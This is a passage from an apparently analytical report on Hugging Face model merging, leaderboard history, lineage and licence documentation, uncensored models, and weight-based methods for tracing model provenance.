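The best evidence that merging works comes from experiments that don't select the best-scoring merges. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and 12 fine-tuned versions of each that other people had published. They merged randomly chosen sets of these versions with six methods and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest of the six, improved the models reliably. The table averages its results over the four base models.

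| Fine-tuned versions merged | Share that beat the base model | Average difference from the base model | Average difference from the best fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merge) | 25% | −1.11 points | −1.22 points |
| 2 | 49% | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 | +0.60 |
| 8 | 100% | +0.87 | +0.97 |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 | +1.13 |

Most of the fine-tuned versions were worse than their base model on these general tests, yet a merge of all 12 beat the base in every family. Selection cannot explain this, because Hitit and colleagues chose the sets at random and every set of six or more improved on the base. The comparison with the best fine-tuned version is slightly unfair to the merges, since that version is the best of 12 and its score may include some luck. The gain is therefore real, but it is small, generally below 1%, and depends on the family. For Llama 3.1 8B, one fine-tuned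 version was unusually strong, and the average score of the merges was below its score at every merge size.

The other methods did less well. TIES, which discards small and conflicting weight changes before combining the rest, gained an average of 0.13 points with 12 versions. Two newer, more elaborate methods lost 2.4 and 5.4 points. Hitit and colleagues explain that these methods were designed for models with clearly separate skills, but models from the hub often overlap or conflict.

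Hobbyists often merged only two models at a time, and random pairs in this study were no better than the base model. But hobbyists did not choose at random, and a well-chosen pair can do better. In *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024) started with three fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, one of them particularly good at mathematics. They merged these in pairs, kept the best models and merged again. The best original model averaged 66.3% on TruthfulQA, Winogrande and GSM8K, and the second generation of merges reached 68.7%.

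Progress then stopped in the third generation, whose best score was 68.6%, because the remaining models had become too similar. Hu and colleagues measure this similarity, which they call kinship, by comparing how each model's weights differ from those of the common base. A kinship of 1 means two models changed in the same way, and 0 means their changes are unrelated. The parents in the stalled round had a kinship of 0.93 to 0.95. When Hu and colleagues brought in a less closely related model, with a kinship of 0.24, the score rose to 69.1%.

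They found the same pattern in the family tree of yamshadow experiment28-7B, one of the top merges on the leaderboard, where performance rose quickly at first and then levelled off as the parents became more alike. The late merges in these long chains therefore probably did not climb the rankings by gaining new abilities. The gains in the controlled experiment are more convincing, but they may also be partly luck, because the procedure kept the highest scorers at each step.

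The merge method and the order of merging also affect scores. When Hu and colleagues merged the same three models one after another with SLERP, the average ranged from 58.8% to 68.1% depending on the order. A TIES merge scored only 8.8% on GSM8K. People who publish only their best attempts omit such failures, so the merges on a leaderboard make merging look more effective than it usually is.

Labonne's automerger picked two models at random from the leaderboard's top 20, merged them by SLERP or DARE-TIES and published the result without such filtering. In *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*, kosti collected test scores for 110 of these merges. SLERP seemed to produce slightly more high scorers and DARE-TIES slightly more poor ones, but kosti considered the data too limited for a firm comparison. The analysis doesn't include the parents' scores, so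 it can't show whether the merges improved on them.

The 110 merges may not be a fair sample of the program's output. Automerger chose SLERP 40% of the time, so about 44 of them should be SLERP merges, but kosti's dataset has 61. That difference is very unlikely to be chance, so some DARE-TIES merges are probably missing. The data do show that merges from the top of the leaderboard were used to make new merges. The most frequent base model, used 14 times, was StrangeMerges_32-7B-slerp, itself a merge judging by its name. Experiment26-7B, one of the three models with inflated scores in the ConStat study, was the base for another 10.

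Merging therefore had some benefit, particularly when the parents had different strengths. Labonne also thought that the merges performed better than uncontaminated models, and Phil337, one of their harshest critics, named the merge Trinity v1 as a personal favourite. But a gain of one to three points does not justify ranking hundreds of 7B merges above much larger models.

### The second leaderboard and its closure

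Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard in June 2024, explaining that models had saturated the old benchmarks. The new board used six harder ones, which Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* lists:

- IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, such as a word limit.
- MuSR tests reasoning over several steps.
- GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.
- MATH consists of competition mathematics problems.
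- BBH is a collection of varied reasoning tasks.
- MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

Merges on the old board had averaged around 76, but even in January 2025 the best models on the new one averaged about 45. The ranking also changed considerably. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the new leaderboard gave "a very different picture" of which models were best. This is what one would expect if many of the old scores had reflected the old tests rather than general ability, though harder questions would also reorder models whose old scores did reflect general ability.

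The change of benchmarks did not solve the labelling problem. The new board had a category for "base merges and moerges", but submitters still chose the category themselves. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, fblgit, the maker of una-cybertron, complained about a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that was described as merged but had been submitted as non-merged. fblgit claimed there were more such cases in the top 50, and Hugging Face agreed to flag any that users reported. Merges evidently still reached the upper ranks, but again there is no count of them.

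Volunteers and small companies supplied most of the entries. Hugging Face's *CO₂ Emissions and Models Performance* (2025) analysed 2,742 models from the new board. Only 341 came from what it calls official providers, such as large companies and research groups, and the other 88% were community releases. The analysis noted that community models often gave shorter answers than the originals, and suggested that their makers may have adapted them to the benchmarks. It also named contamination with MATH and IFEval questions as a possible cause, but did not test for it.

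Errors in the scoring software could matter as much as selection. Hugging Face's software had rejected some correct answers to MATH problems because of their formatting, so the company rescored 3,751 submissions in February 2025. According to TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, the correction raised the average MATH score by 4.66 points and moved some models more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

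Soon afterwards, on 14 March 2025, burtenshaw announced the leaderboard's retirement in a post on Hugging Face and recommended specialized boards instead. One developer replied angrily that independent model makers now had nowhere to compare their work with others'. By then Hugging Face had evaluated over 11,000 models across the leaderboard's two versions.

No single board has taken over its role on the hub. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* describes separate rankings attached to individual benchmark datasets, so merges no longer compete on one overall average. Hugging Face's *Hug Contributors Leaderboard* page links to a specialized board, the "Uncensored General Intelligence Leaderboard", where altered models might be expected to do well, but the page does not show which models lead it. Whether merges or uncensored models lead any general or specialized leaderboard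 in 2026 remains an open question.

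## How completely are parents, methods and licences recorded?

Uploaders leave most of this information out. Across Hugging Face, fewer than 30% of models name a parent, fewer than 15% report accuracy and 8% include licence details, according to Horwitz and colleagues. Records are fuller in surveys of uncensored models, partly because the surveys could only include models whose pages revealed something. Licence labels also tend to become more permissive as people modify and republish models, so a label may list rights that the parent's owner never granted.

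### Documentation across the hub

Some of the 70% or more of models without a named parent were trained from scratch, so they have no parent. Nobody has counted how many do have a parent that is missing from the record.

The 8% for licences seems too low if it means models with any licence label. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 parent-child links in a snapshot of 1.86 million models. If both models in each link had a licence, the licensed children alone would make up roughly one in six of all models, since few models have several parents. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier audit in which 35% of models had a recognizable licence tag. Horwitz and colleagues may have counted only fuller licence details, though they do not define the term.

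They also give inconsistent figures for the share of models without a card, over 50% in one passage and over 60% in two others. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models, which leaves 33% without. The 60% figure is attributed to three earlier papers, so it may be older, but the gap between 50% and 33% is harder to explain.

The hub's growth alone cannot explain the lower percentage of models without cards. Horwitz and colleagues describe a hub of over 1.5 million models, so at 50%, more than 750,000 had no card. The later, larger snapshot has only about 613,000 without one. New uploads with cards would not reduce that number, so people would also have had to delete many old models without cards or add cards to them.

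The two studies more likely used different definitions of a card. Laufer and colleagues counted every card they could download, and the shortest had 11 characters. If Horwitz and colleagues did not count empty templates and software-written stubs, they would have had to exclude about a quarter of the cards (17 of the 67 percentage points) to arrive at 50%. This is possible, because about 30% of derivatives have a card with the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues found these phrases only on fine-tuned models and adapters, and attribute them to the software used to make both. The 30% therefore excludes the cards that MergeKit writes for merges and the templates that converters fill in, so the full share of software-written cards is presumably higher.

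Laufer and colleagues also report that nearly every model in a family tree has a card. However, a derivative is linked to its parent through the card's base_model field, so the trees leave out the worst-documented derivatives, those with no card. The finding therefore does not show that derivatives in general are well documented.

### Popular models have better records

Several papers from 2026 cover only models that people use, and they find much more information. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, selected the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads from a set of 2.94 million. They used a program to turn each model's public page into a "bill of materials", a machine-readable list of the model's components, data and licence.

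| Information on record | Whole hub, cited by Jewitt and colleagues | Over 100 downloads, Erfan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 35% | 73% |
| Training datasets | 7% | 39% |

The whole-hub figures are older, so change over time could explain some of the difference. But the 97,940 models are only 3% of the hub, so their records could be complete even if the hub-wide average is low.

On average, the lists covered 19.5% of the items that the program expects from a model card, such as limitations, safety risks and energy use. Their overall completeness averaged 54 out of 100. Both numbers reflect more than what uploaders wrote. The program found the basic required fields for every model, which raises all the scores, but two other fields were empty for all 97,940 models. This is probably because Hugging Face pages have no obvious place for those two fields or because the program looks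 in the wrong place.

Results can vary widely with the sample. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found evaluation metrics on more than 90%, while Horwitz and colleagues found accuracy figures for fewer than 15% of models on the hub. The smaller study left out models without cards, and a card can discuss metrics without giving a result in a structured form that a program can collect.

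Popular models also have longer cards. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 66,909 models that were at least six months old, had files of at least 300 MiB and had two or more likes. Cards in the top tenth by downloads had a median of 451 words, compared with 234 in the bottom four fifths. Even the lower group is better known than most of the hub, because 93% of the models that met the age and size requirements had fewer than two likes. The study doesn't show that longer cards attract users, because companies with well-known models may have more staff to write them.

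Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed, available training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025. Even a complete list of parents may not show what data a merged or uncensored model was trained on, because its lineage often leads back to a base model whose developer has not released the training data.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that cards mostly describe how developers built a model and include too little about its limitations and evaluation. For a refusal-ablated model, evaluation is more useful than build details because a user needs to know how often the model still refuses and whether the edit damaged its other abilities. The parent's card cannot provide this information.

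### What uploaders disclose about uncensored models

The surveys of uncensored models give higher rates of missing information. In the 10a Labs survey, 21% of the original uncensored models give no sign of the technique used, and 6.3% of all entries (777 of 12,360) have no identifiable base model. Most of these 777 are repackaged copies of models with invented names. The survey also gives a figure of 4% for models of unknown origin, without explaining the difference.

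An identifiable base model is a weaker standard than a recorded parent. A name like "Qwen3-8B-abliterated" shows that a model belongs to the Qwen family even if its base_model field is empty, but not whether the uploader started from Alibaba's release or from someone else's fine-tuned version. The 6.3% is therefore not directly comparable with the 70% or more of models on the whole hub that have no recorded parent.

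In a study by Lin and colleagues, two security professionals read the descriptions, tags and configuration files of all 11,598 models in the survey. They could tell how 98% of the models had been made, but far fewer pages gave details.

| How people made the model | Models | Detail on the page | Models with this detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal ablation | 548 | script used | 180 (33%) |
| Training or fine-tuning | 1,620 | type of training | 562 (35%) |
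| Training or fine-tuning | 1,620 | datasets | 637 (39%) |
| Training or fine-tuning | 1,620 | software | 451 (28%) |
| Merging | 744 | software | 583 (78%) |

The 180 ablated models with a recorded script used just six scripts between them. For the other 368, a reader knows that somebody suppressed the model's refusals but not which program they used, so it is hard to compare two such models or explain why one still refuses more than the other. Of the 562 models with a stated type of training, 523 used methods that adjust only a small set of weights, and the other 39 had all their weights trained.

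Merges are the best documented, probably because MergeKit writes their cards by default, so an uploader has to do extra work to hide the tool. Ablation scripts could achieve a similar result by writing their own names and settings into the card.

All these percentages cover only models that the surveys' keyword searches could find. An ablated model with a neutral name and no card is counted neither among the models that disclose their method nor among those that do not. The 548 ablated models are those whose makers disclosed the ablation, so the one third that name a script are a third of the disclosed cases, not of all ablated models.

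The effect can be large. Suppose a search finds 600 of 1,000 ablated models, and developers name a script for 200 of those 600. The survey would report 33%, but if developers name no script for the 400 missed models, the true rate is 20%. Under that condition, the true rate is the reported rate multiplied by the share of models found, which neither team measured. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some developers hide or falsify their metadata, and they call their total a lower bound.

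### A merge of six models

A complete record of the role-play model SwallowMaid-8B-L3-SPPO-abliterated would have to list the six models it combines, the three stages of merging and the methods used. According to Lin and colleagues, its maker used both weighted averaging and task arithmetic, and at least 20 other uncensored models also combine several merge methods. The model's name suggests its size, the Llama 3 family and the ablation, but it doesn't identify the six parents.

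Lin and colleagues do not list the six, so the following version uses letters for names and invented proportions. B and E are the two uncensored models, and E is a fine-tune of F.

| Stage | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5·A + 0.5·B | X |
| 2 | 0.5·X + 0.25·C + 0.25·D | Y |
| 3 | Y + 0.4·(E − F) | finished model |

Substituting X and Y gives the finished weights in one line:

w = 0.25·A + 0.25·B + 0.25·C + 0.25·D + 0.4·(E − F)

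The maker can enter all six parents in the base_model field, but the field does not record stages or proportions, so a reader could not tell that B supplies a quarter of the average while F serves only as a reference point. If the maker instead publishes Y separately, the finished model's page may list only Y, E and F. The reader then has to open Y's page to learn about the other four.

Suppose C's maker renames it. A person may still reach the page if the hub forwards the old address, but a program that compares names as text will treat the old name as an unknown model. C's documentation still exists, but the link to it is broken.

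Deleting B does more harm, because its card, licence and list of datasets disappear while its weights remain part of the mixture. Nobody can repeat stage 1 without a saved copy of B. Readers also lose the evidence that B was uncensored, which was one of two reasons to expect the finished model to answer harmful requests.

D could cause problems even if nobody changes it. If D is a merge of four models but its page names no parents, the finished model descends from at least nine models: A, B, C, E, F and D's four parents. Any of those four might be uncensored, have been trained on benchmark questions or have a licence that prohibits commercial use. The finished model's page could omit all of this and still be accurate in every detail.

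Gaps also become more likely as the number of parents grows. If each of six parents had a 6.3% chance of having no identifiable base model, as in the 10a Labs survey, the chance that all six could be traced to a known family would be

0.937⁶ ≈ 0.68,

so about one such merge in three would have at least one parent of unknown origin. The real proportion may be lower, because people who merge models often reuse the same well-known parents. But the calculation covers only the parents' families. Tracing every intermediate step is harder, as the untagged merges on the leaderboard showed.

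A published MergeKit configuration, such as the 433-byte recipe mentioned in the first section, avoids many of these problems because it records the parents, the method and the proportions. As long as the parents are online, anyone can check the record by running the configuration again and comparing the result with the published weights. Checking a merge like SwallowMaid this way requires a recipe for each of its three stages.

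A recipe may still not be enough to reproduce a model. Nobody else can use a recipe that takes its input from a folder on the maker's own computer. A recipe that names a parent but not its version may produce different weights after the parent's maker uploads an update. Recipes also omit any training done after the merge, which was common among leaderboard competitors. If someone deletes a parent, the recipe still names it but no longer runs, and researchers would have to look for traces of that parent in the merged model's weights.

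Lin and colleagues count merges whose software is named, whether or not the full recipe is published. The share of merges that users could repeat with a named tool is therefore at most the 78% in the table, and may be much lower.

### Cards get shorter down the family tree

Laufer and colleagues found that a child's card is on average about 5,000 characters shorter than its parent's, or roughly half the length. A few enormous cards, the longest with 18 million characters, strongly affect these averages, so the typical difference may be smaller.

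A short model card can be as good as a longer one. A fine-tuned model's page can link to its parent's card instead of repeating it, and two sentences naming the parent, the ablation tool and its settings would be more useful than many existing cards. Copying the parent's card can mislead readers, because once an uploader ablates a model, the safety tests described in the original text no longer apply to the weights.

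The link to the parent matters more when a model's card is short, because readers then have to rely on the pages of the models it came from. A GGUF copy with a template card is adequately documented as long as its parent's page is online and complete. If that page is removed, the template may be the only documentation left.

### Licences become more permissive

Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 links between parent and child models and found that 14.98%, or about 48,000, connect models with different licences. They looked for the ordering of the 20 most common licences that best matched these changes, and 84% of the changes went from an earlier licence in this ordering to a later one. Random changes would have gone each way about equally often.

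Google's Gemma licence comes first, followed by those for Llama 3.1 and 3.2. MIT and Apache 2.0, which allow almost any use, come later and are the licences that Gemma derivatives most often switch to. Licences later in the order are generally more permissive, with exceptions such as a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use but comes directly after Apache 2.0.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness would produce a similar pattern, since a developer who always picks Apache 2.0 from the menu would replace restrictive licences with a permissive one without having any view on openness or enforcement.

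Studies that follow models into software find an even larger change. Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model to an application on GitHub. Permissive licences remained throughout the chain in 95.1% of cases, while every category with stronger obligations did so in less than 7%. From model to application, licences written specifically for AI models, such as Llama's, remained in 4.2% of cases. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) puts the share of applications that kept such a licence's obligations even lower, at 0.4%.

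These numbers are weaker evidence of wrongdoing than the drift between models. An application's licence normally covers only its own code. If the program just downloads a Llama model from the hub when a user runs it, the developer can release the code under the MIT licence without claiming to relicense Llama. Users still have to follow Llama's terms, though, and they won't learn this from the application's licence. The study also covers only the 7.1% of models on the hub that declare their training data.

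### When does a new label breach the old terms?

An uploader can license their own changes but cannot grant rights that belong to the parent's owner. Whether a new licence label breaches the parent's licence therefore depends on what that licence requires.

| Parent's licence | Child's label | Does the change breach the parent's terms? |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Apache 2.0 | No, if the uploader keeps the parent's licence text and copyright notice |
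| Gemma | Apache 2.0 | Yes, unless the uploader also passes on Gemma's agreement and its restrictions |
| Creative Commons, non-commercial | MIT | Yes, because the label offers commercial use that the owner prohibited |
| Creative Commons, share-alike | MIT | Yes, because derivatives must keep the same terms |
| None | Any | The owner gave no permission, so the label has no legal basis |

This assumes, as Jewitt and colleagues do, that copyright covers a model's weights. It also assumes that the owner has no separate agreement with the uploader.

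The Gemma row is particularly relevant to uncensored models. Gemma's terms, as Laufer and colleagues quote them, require anyone who distributes a derivative to give recipients a copy of the agreement. They also prohibit sexually explicit uses, including sexual chatbots. Someone who downloads an ablated Gemma model labelled Apache might never learn of either condition.

The last row covers many models, since most on the hub have no recognizable licence tag. By default, the owner of a model without a licence keeps all rights, though people often read a missing licence as permission. The licence label on a final application doesn't show whether anybody upstream granted the rights. Jewitt and colleagues found that 80.3% of chains that included a model without a declared licence ended in an application that had one.

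A merge has to satisfy the terms of all its parents. If five of SwallowMaid's six parents allowed commercial use and one did not, nobody could safely sell access to the result. Two parents with incompatible share-alike licences would be worse, because each licence would require the merge to carry that parent's terms, and no single label could comply with both. The Apache label on Nightjar, the invented merge in the first section, may have been a breach, depending on Fellside's conditions, which a reader can find only by following the lineage back to Tarn-8B.

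Some of the 48,000 label changes are lawful, like the one in the first row of the table, and some breaches involve no label change, so the total is not a count of breaches. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive licences. All three licences require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and the copyright notice. The licence text was missing from 95.8% of the repositories, and only 3.2% had both. Large organizations did no better than hobbyists, and 1.5% of the models and datasets from the major ones in the study had both.

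Licence texts are probably missing largely because choosing a licence from the hub's menu adds only a label. Few owners of permissively licensed models are likely to sue over a missing file, but people who later build on those models cannot pass on a notice they never received.

### Uncensored models in paid services

Lin and colleagues checked the licences of the 98 open uncensored models used by the 52 web applications in their survey. They found that 25 of the models (25.5%) had licences that prohibit commercial use, and that 25 of the applications used at least one of these models.

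Lin and colleagues describe all 25 applications as violating the licences, but this depends on what counts as commercial use. Their pricing figures imply that about 15 of the 52 applications are free. Even if all 15 are among the 25, at least 10 paid services were using models whose licences prohibit commercial use. A free service may also be commercial, for example if it earns money from advertising. But an operator may have bought a separate licence, which would not appear on the model's page.

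The 25.5% could also be too low, because Lin and colleagues judged each model by its own licence and did not check its parents'. If an uploader ablated a non-commercial model and labelled the result MIT, it would count as unrestricted. The drift towards permissive licences makes such cases likely, particularly among merges, because one non-commercial ancestor is enough to restrict a merge.

The figure also excludes breaches of other terms. Lin and colleagues classed another 21 of the models as having limited restrictions, a group that covers the Gemma, Llama and Qwen licences. These licences allow most companies to charge for a service but can still restrict its content. An erotic role-play site that runs a Gemma derivative could comply with Gemma's commercial terms but violate its ban on sexual chatbots. Since 37 of the 52 applications offer erotic role-play, this kind of breach may be as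 common as the one Lin and colleagues counted.

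## Can a model's origins be recovered from its weights?

Researchers can only partly recover a model's origins from its weights. They can reliably tell whether two models share an ancestor, and for ordinary fine-tuned models they can usually tell which came first. Nobody has yet shown how to find the unknown parents of a merge. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models on the hub name a parent. Weight-based methods could fill many of these gaps, because every open-weight model comes with its weights.

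### Subtracting one model from another

A network stores most of its weights in matrices, which are grids of numbers. The table shows an invented three-by-three matrix from a parent model and the corresponding matrix from two child models, one made by refusal ablation and one by full fine-tuning.

| Parent | Ablated child | Ablated minus parent | Fine-tuned child | Fine-tuned minus parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
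| 4, 2, 6 | 1, 1, 2 | −3, −1, −4 | 4.1, 1.9, 6.2 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 |
| 2, 0, 2 | −1, −1, −2 | −3, −1, −4 | 1.8, 0.1, 2.1 | −0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |
| 1, 5, 3 | 1, 5, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.1, 5.2, 2.9 | 0.1, 0.2, −0.1 |

Each row of the matrix produces one output number. Suppose the refusal direction points equally along the first two outputs. To erase it, the maker takes the average of the top two rows, (3, 1, 4), and subtracts it from both. The first two outputs now always add to zero, so the matrix's output has no component along the refusal direction.

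Every row of the resulting difference is a multiple of (3, 1, 4), so the matrix has rank one. Rank is the number of independent rows needed to build all the others. Fine-tuning changed all nine entries slightly, and its difference has rank three, the highest possible for a three-by-three matrix. In a real model with thousands of rows, a rank-one difference would stand out as a sign of a narrow edit.

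Adapters leave a similar trace. LoRA, the most common kind, adds a matrix of limited rank to each layer it changes. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, 2024) point out that two models fine-tuned from the same parent with rank-16 adapters each differ from it by a matrix of rank 16 at most, but can differ from each other by one of rank 32. The model with the lowest-rank differences from the others is therefore probably the parent.

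A plain average of two known parents is just as easy to recognize. Rearranging the merging formula from the first section gives A's share at any position:

a = (w − wB) / (wA − wB)

If A has the row (4, 2, 6), B has (8, 4, 2) and the merge has (5, 2.5, 5), all three positions give a = 0.75. In a real model, billions of positions giving the same value would leave no reasonable doubt that it was merged from A and B.

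The method fails if B is missing. If A's share is 0.75, B's row was (8, 4, 2), and if it is 0.5, B's row was (6, 3, 4). Both fit the merge exactly. Subtracting A from the merge gives the direction from A to B but not the distance.

When a model has been merged in several stages, its weights don't show what those stages were. The invented six-parent merge in the previous section can be written as a single sum, in which B contributes a quarter. Someone with all six parents could solve for the six shares, but would not learn whether the maker averaged four models at once or halved B's share twice. If one parent is missing, the calculation still returns shares for the rest, but overstates the share of any model that resembles the missing one. With methods that discard some changes, such as TIES and DARE, the calculated shares differ between positions in the weights. Training after the merge adds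 changes that no mixture of the parents can explain.

### Are two models related?

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, call two models independent if their training started from separate random weights. Their test uses the order of the units inside a layer, which is arbitrary but, as the first section noted, survives fine-tuning. Unit 17 in one model therefore usually corresponds to unit 17 in a related model, but has no special connection to unit 17 in an independent one. The test has four steps:

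1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how similar each unit's weights in one are to each unit's weights in the other.
2. Pair the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Compare this pairing with the original order, using r = 1 − 6·Σd² / (h(h² − 1)), where h is the number of units and d is how many places a unit's partner lies from the unit's own position.
4. Turn r into a p-value, the probability that independent models would match this well by chance, and combine the p-values of all layers.

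With four units, r = 1 if each unit pairs with the unit of the same number. If units 1 to 4 pair with units 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared distances add up to 10 and r = 0, the average for unrelated models.

Zhu and colleagues ran the test on 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral AI model, is related to Llama 2 70B. It classified two models trained on the same data from different random starting weights as independent, so similar training alone did not produce a false positive.

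The result doesn't show how the models are related. Two models count as dependent whether one derives from the other or both share an ancestor, even a distant one. On a hub where most uncensored models descend from a few families, a positive result for two Llama derivatives adds little to what their names already suggest.

When the weights are unavailable, as with a model behind a website, investigators have to compare outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same random prompts to a suspect model, a possible parent and a set of unrelated control models. They record only the first token of each answer and count how often the suspect's matches each other model's. They conclude that the suspect derives from the possible parent only if the two match significantly more often than the suspect and any control.

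For example, suppose the suspect model agrees with the possible parent on 400 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest of ten controls on 340. A standard test comparing the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.003. This is below 0.005, the strictest threshold after correcting for ten comparisons, so the suspect counts as a derivative.

The test had 90–95% precision and 80–90% recall on two collections totaling over 600 Hugging Face models. More prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because the test also picked up similarities unrelated to descent. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four random controls, precision fell to 55% on one collection and below 10% on the other, which included many specialized models. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) later applied the test to 176 other models. It found 146 of 160 related pairs and raised one false alarm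 among 2,400 unrelated pairs.

Comparing outputs has a basic weakness, however, because models can become more or less similar in behaviour without any change in ancestry. CodeLlama is derived from Llama 2, but Zhu and colleagues found that its outputs differ more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models do.

Most weight-based tests need two models with the same architecture. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) avoids this by describing every model in terms of the tokens that all the models' vocabularies share. Each layer becomes a set of tables that link these tokens to one another. The tables have the same size for every model and do not depend on the order of the internal units. Ritch compresses the tables into short lists of numbers, then measures the angle between the spaces that the two models' layers span. The angle is 0 for identical models and about 1.57 radians, a right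 angle, for unrelated ones. When four of a model's 28 layers were deleted, the measured angle matched the predicted value of arccos √(24/28) = 0.388 radians.

Ritch tested this distance on 83 documented parent-child pairs and on pairs of unrelated models from different developers. At a threshold that wrongly accepted 1% of the unrelated pairs, it detected 82 of the 83. The exception was Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta made by cutting down an 8-billion-parameter model and training it to imitate larger ones. On another benchmark, Spanner did better than spectral fingerprints, which summarize the overall pattern of a model's matrices. With Spanner, a random pair from the same model series was closer than a random unrelated pair 89% of the time. The figure for the spectral method was 77% in Ritch's rerun and 85% in its developers' own test.

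### Which model came first?

The distance between two models' weights is the same in both directions, so distance alone cannot show which model is the parent. The hub's creation dates can be used for a first guess, but a re-uploaded copy of an old model has a new date.

Li and colleagues identify the parent in a pair of models by using a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. Suppose the parent is at (0, 0), its child is at (1, 0) and the witness, another child, is at (0, 1). The directions from the parent to the other two models form a right angle, whose cosine is 0. From the child, the direction to the witness points partly back toward the parent, so the cosine is 0.71. The method calculates the cosine from each model in the pair and names the one with the lower value as the parent.

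Real models behave much like this picture. In a collection of 176 language models from 16 families, the cosine averaged 0.02 when measured from the parent and 0.55 when measured from the child. The rule identified the parent in 95.3% of decisions with one witness and in 99.4% with all available witnesses. A variant that compares only the main directions of change found the original base model in all 16 families.

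These figures are for pairs that Li and colleagues already knew to be parent and child. Telling such a pair apart from two siblings was harder, with an average accuracy of 82.4% over the two classes. The answers used for scoring came from model cards, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in the cards. Most families have only two generations.

The rule can fail when the child has changed much less than the witness. It works if

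ρ < λ/2,

where ρ is the cosine between the two models' changes from the parent, and λ is the size of the child's change divided by the size of the witness's. Suppose an ablation moves the weights one fiftieth as far as the witness's fine-tuning did, so λ is 0.02. A cosine of just 0.02 between the two changes would then be enough to reverse the answer. A lightly edited model therefore needs a witness that has also changed little.

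### Rebuilding a family tree

MoTHer, a method by Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, reconstructs a whole family tree of models. It first groups models by the distance between their weights, so that each group should contain one family. Within a group, close models are likely to be parent and child. To tell which is the parent, MoTHer uses kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains. The kurtosis of the weights tends to rise during general training and fall during specialized fine-tuning, so among fine-tuned models the one with the higher value is probably the parent. MoTHer then finds the tree with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for each link whose direction contradicts the kurtosis.

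Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen tested MoTHer mainly on image models they had fine-tuned themselves, in trees of 21 models with exactly one parent each. MoTHer placed 94% of links correctly for fully fine-tuned models and 96–100% for adapters. When the trees mixed both methods, accuracy was 90% for each tree but 83% overall, which is odd because the two figures should be close. MoTHer also rebuilt the published history of five Stable Diffusion image models with one mistake.

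MoTHer did much worse on language models than on image models. When Li and colleagues ran it on their collection, it found the right base model in only three of 16 families, and kurtosis gave the right direction of descent for 74.4% of known pairs. Its success on image models is therefore weak evidence that it could map the Llama or Qwen families.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs lineage trees without access to the weights. The method measures the probability each model assigns to examples from various training tasks. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probabilities of that task's examples, and later generations inherit the increase. A child's probabilities should therefore be higher than its parent's on one task and higher than its grandparent's on two. Compared with a sibling's, they should be higher on one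 task and lower on another.

Ogawa and colleagues tested their main method on 25 trees that they built themselves. It chose the correct parent 74% of the time when they had the actual training examples and 56% when they had only similar ones. Random guessing would have been right about one time in six. Distances between the weights recovered every link in every tree, but not which of the two linked models was the parent. The researchers also assume that no model is missing and that the investigator knows all the training tasks, and few families on the hub would meet these conditions.

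### Merges and ablated models

Most tests of lineage methods use models with a single parent. Ogawa and colleagues exclude merges because a model with two parents does not fit into a tree.

In a small experiment, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen merged three unrelated image models in pairs by averaging their weights, then fine-tuned each merge five times. They compared the 15 resulting models with the three possible parents and correctly identified both parents every time. The search was easy because there were only three candidates and their weights were unrelated. On the hub there may be thousands of candidates, and most of them share an ancestor.

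Li and colleagues used TIES and SLERP to merge language models from the same family. With one witness, their rule placed the merge below the family's base model in about 96–97% of cases, but it does not identify which models were merged. Across 32 pairs of a merge and one of its parents, covering 11 merges, Ritch found a median distance of 0.146, close to the median of 0.141 for fine-tuned models and their parents. A short distance therefore shows that a model descends from a particular parent, but not whether it has a second one.

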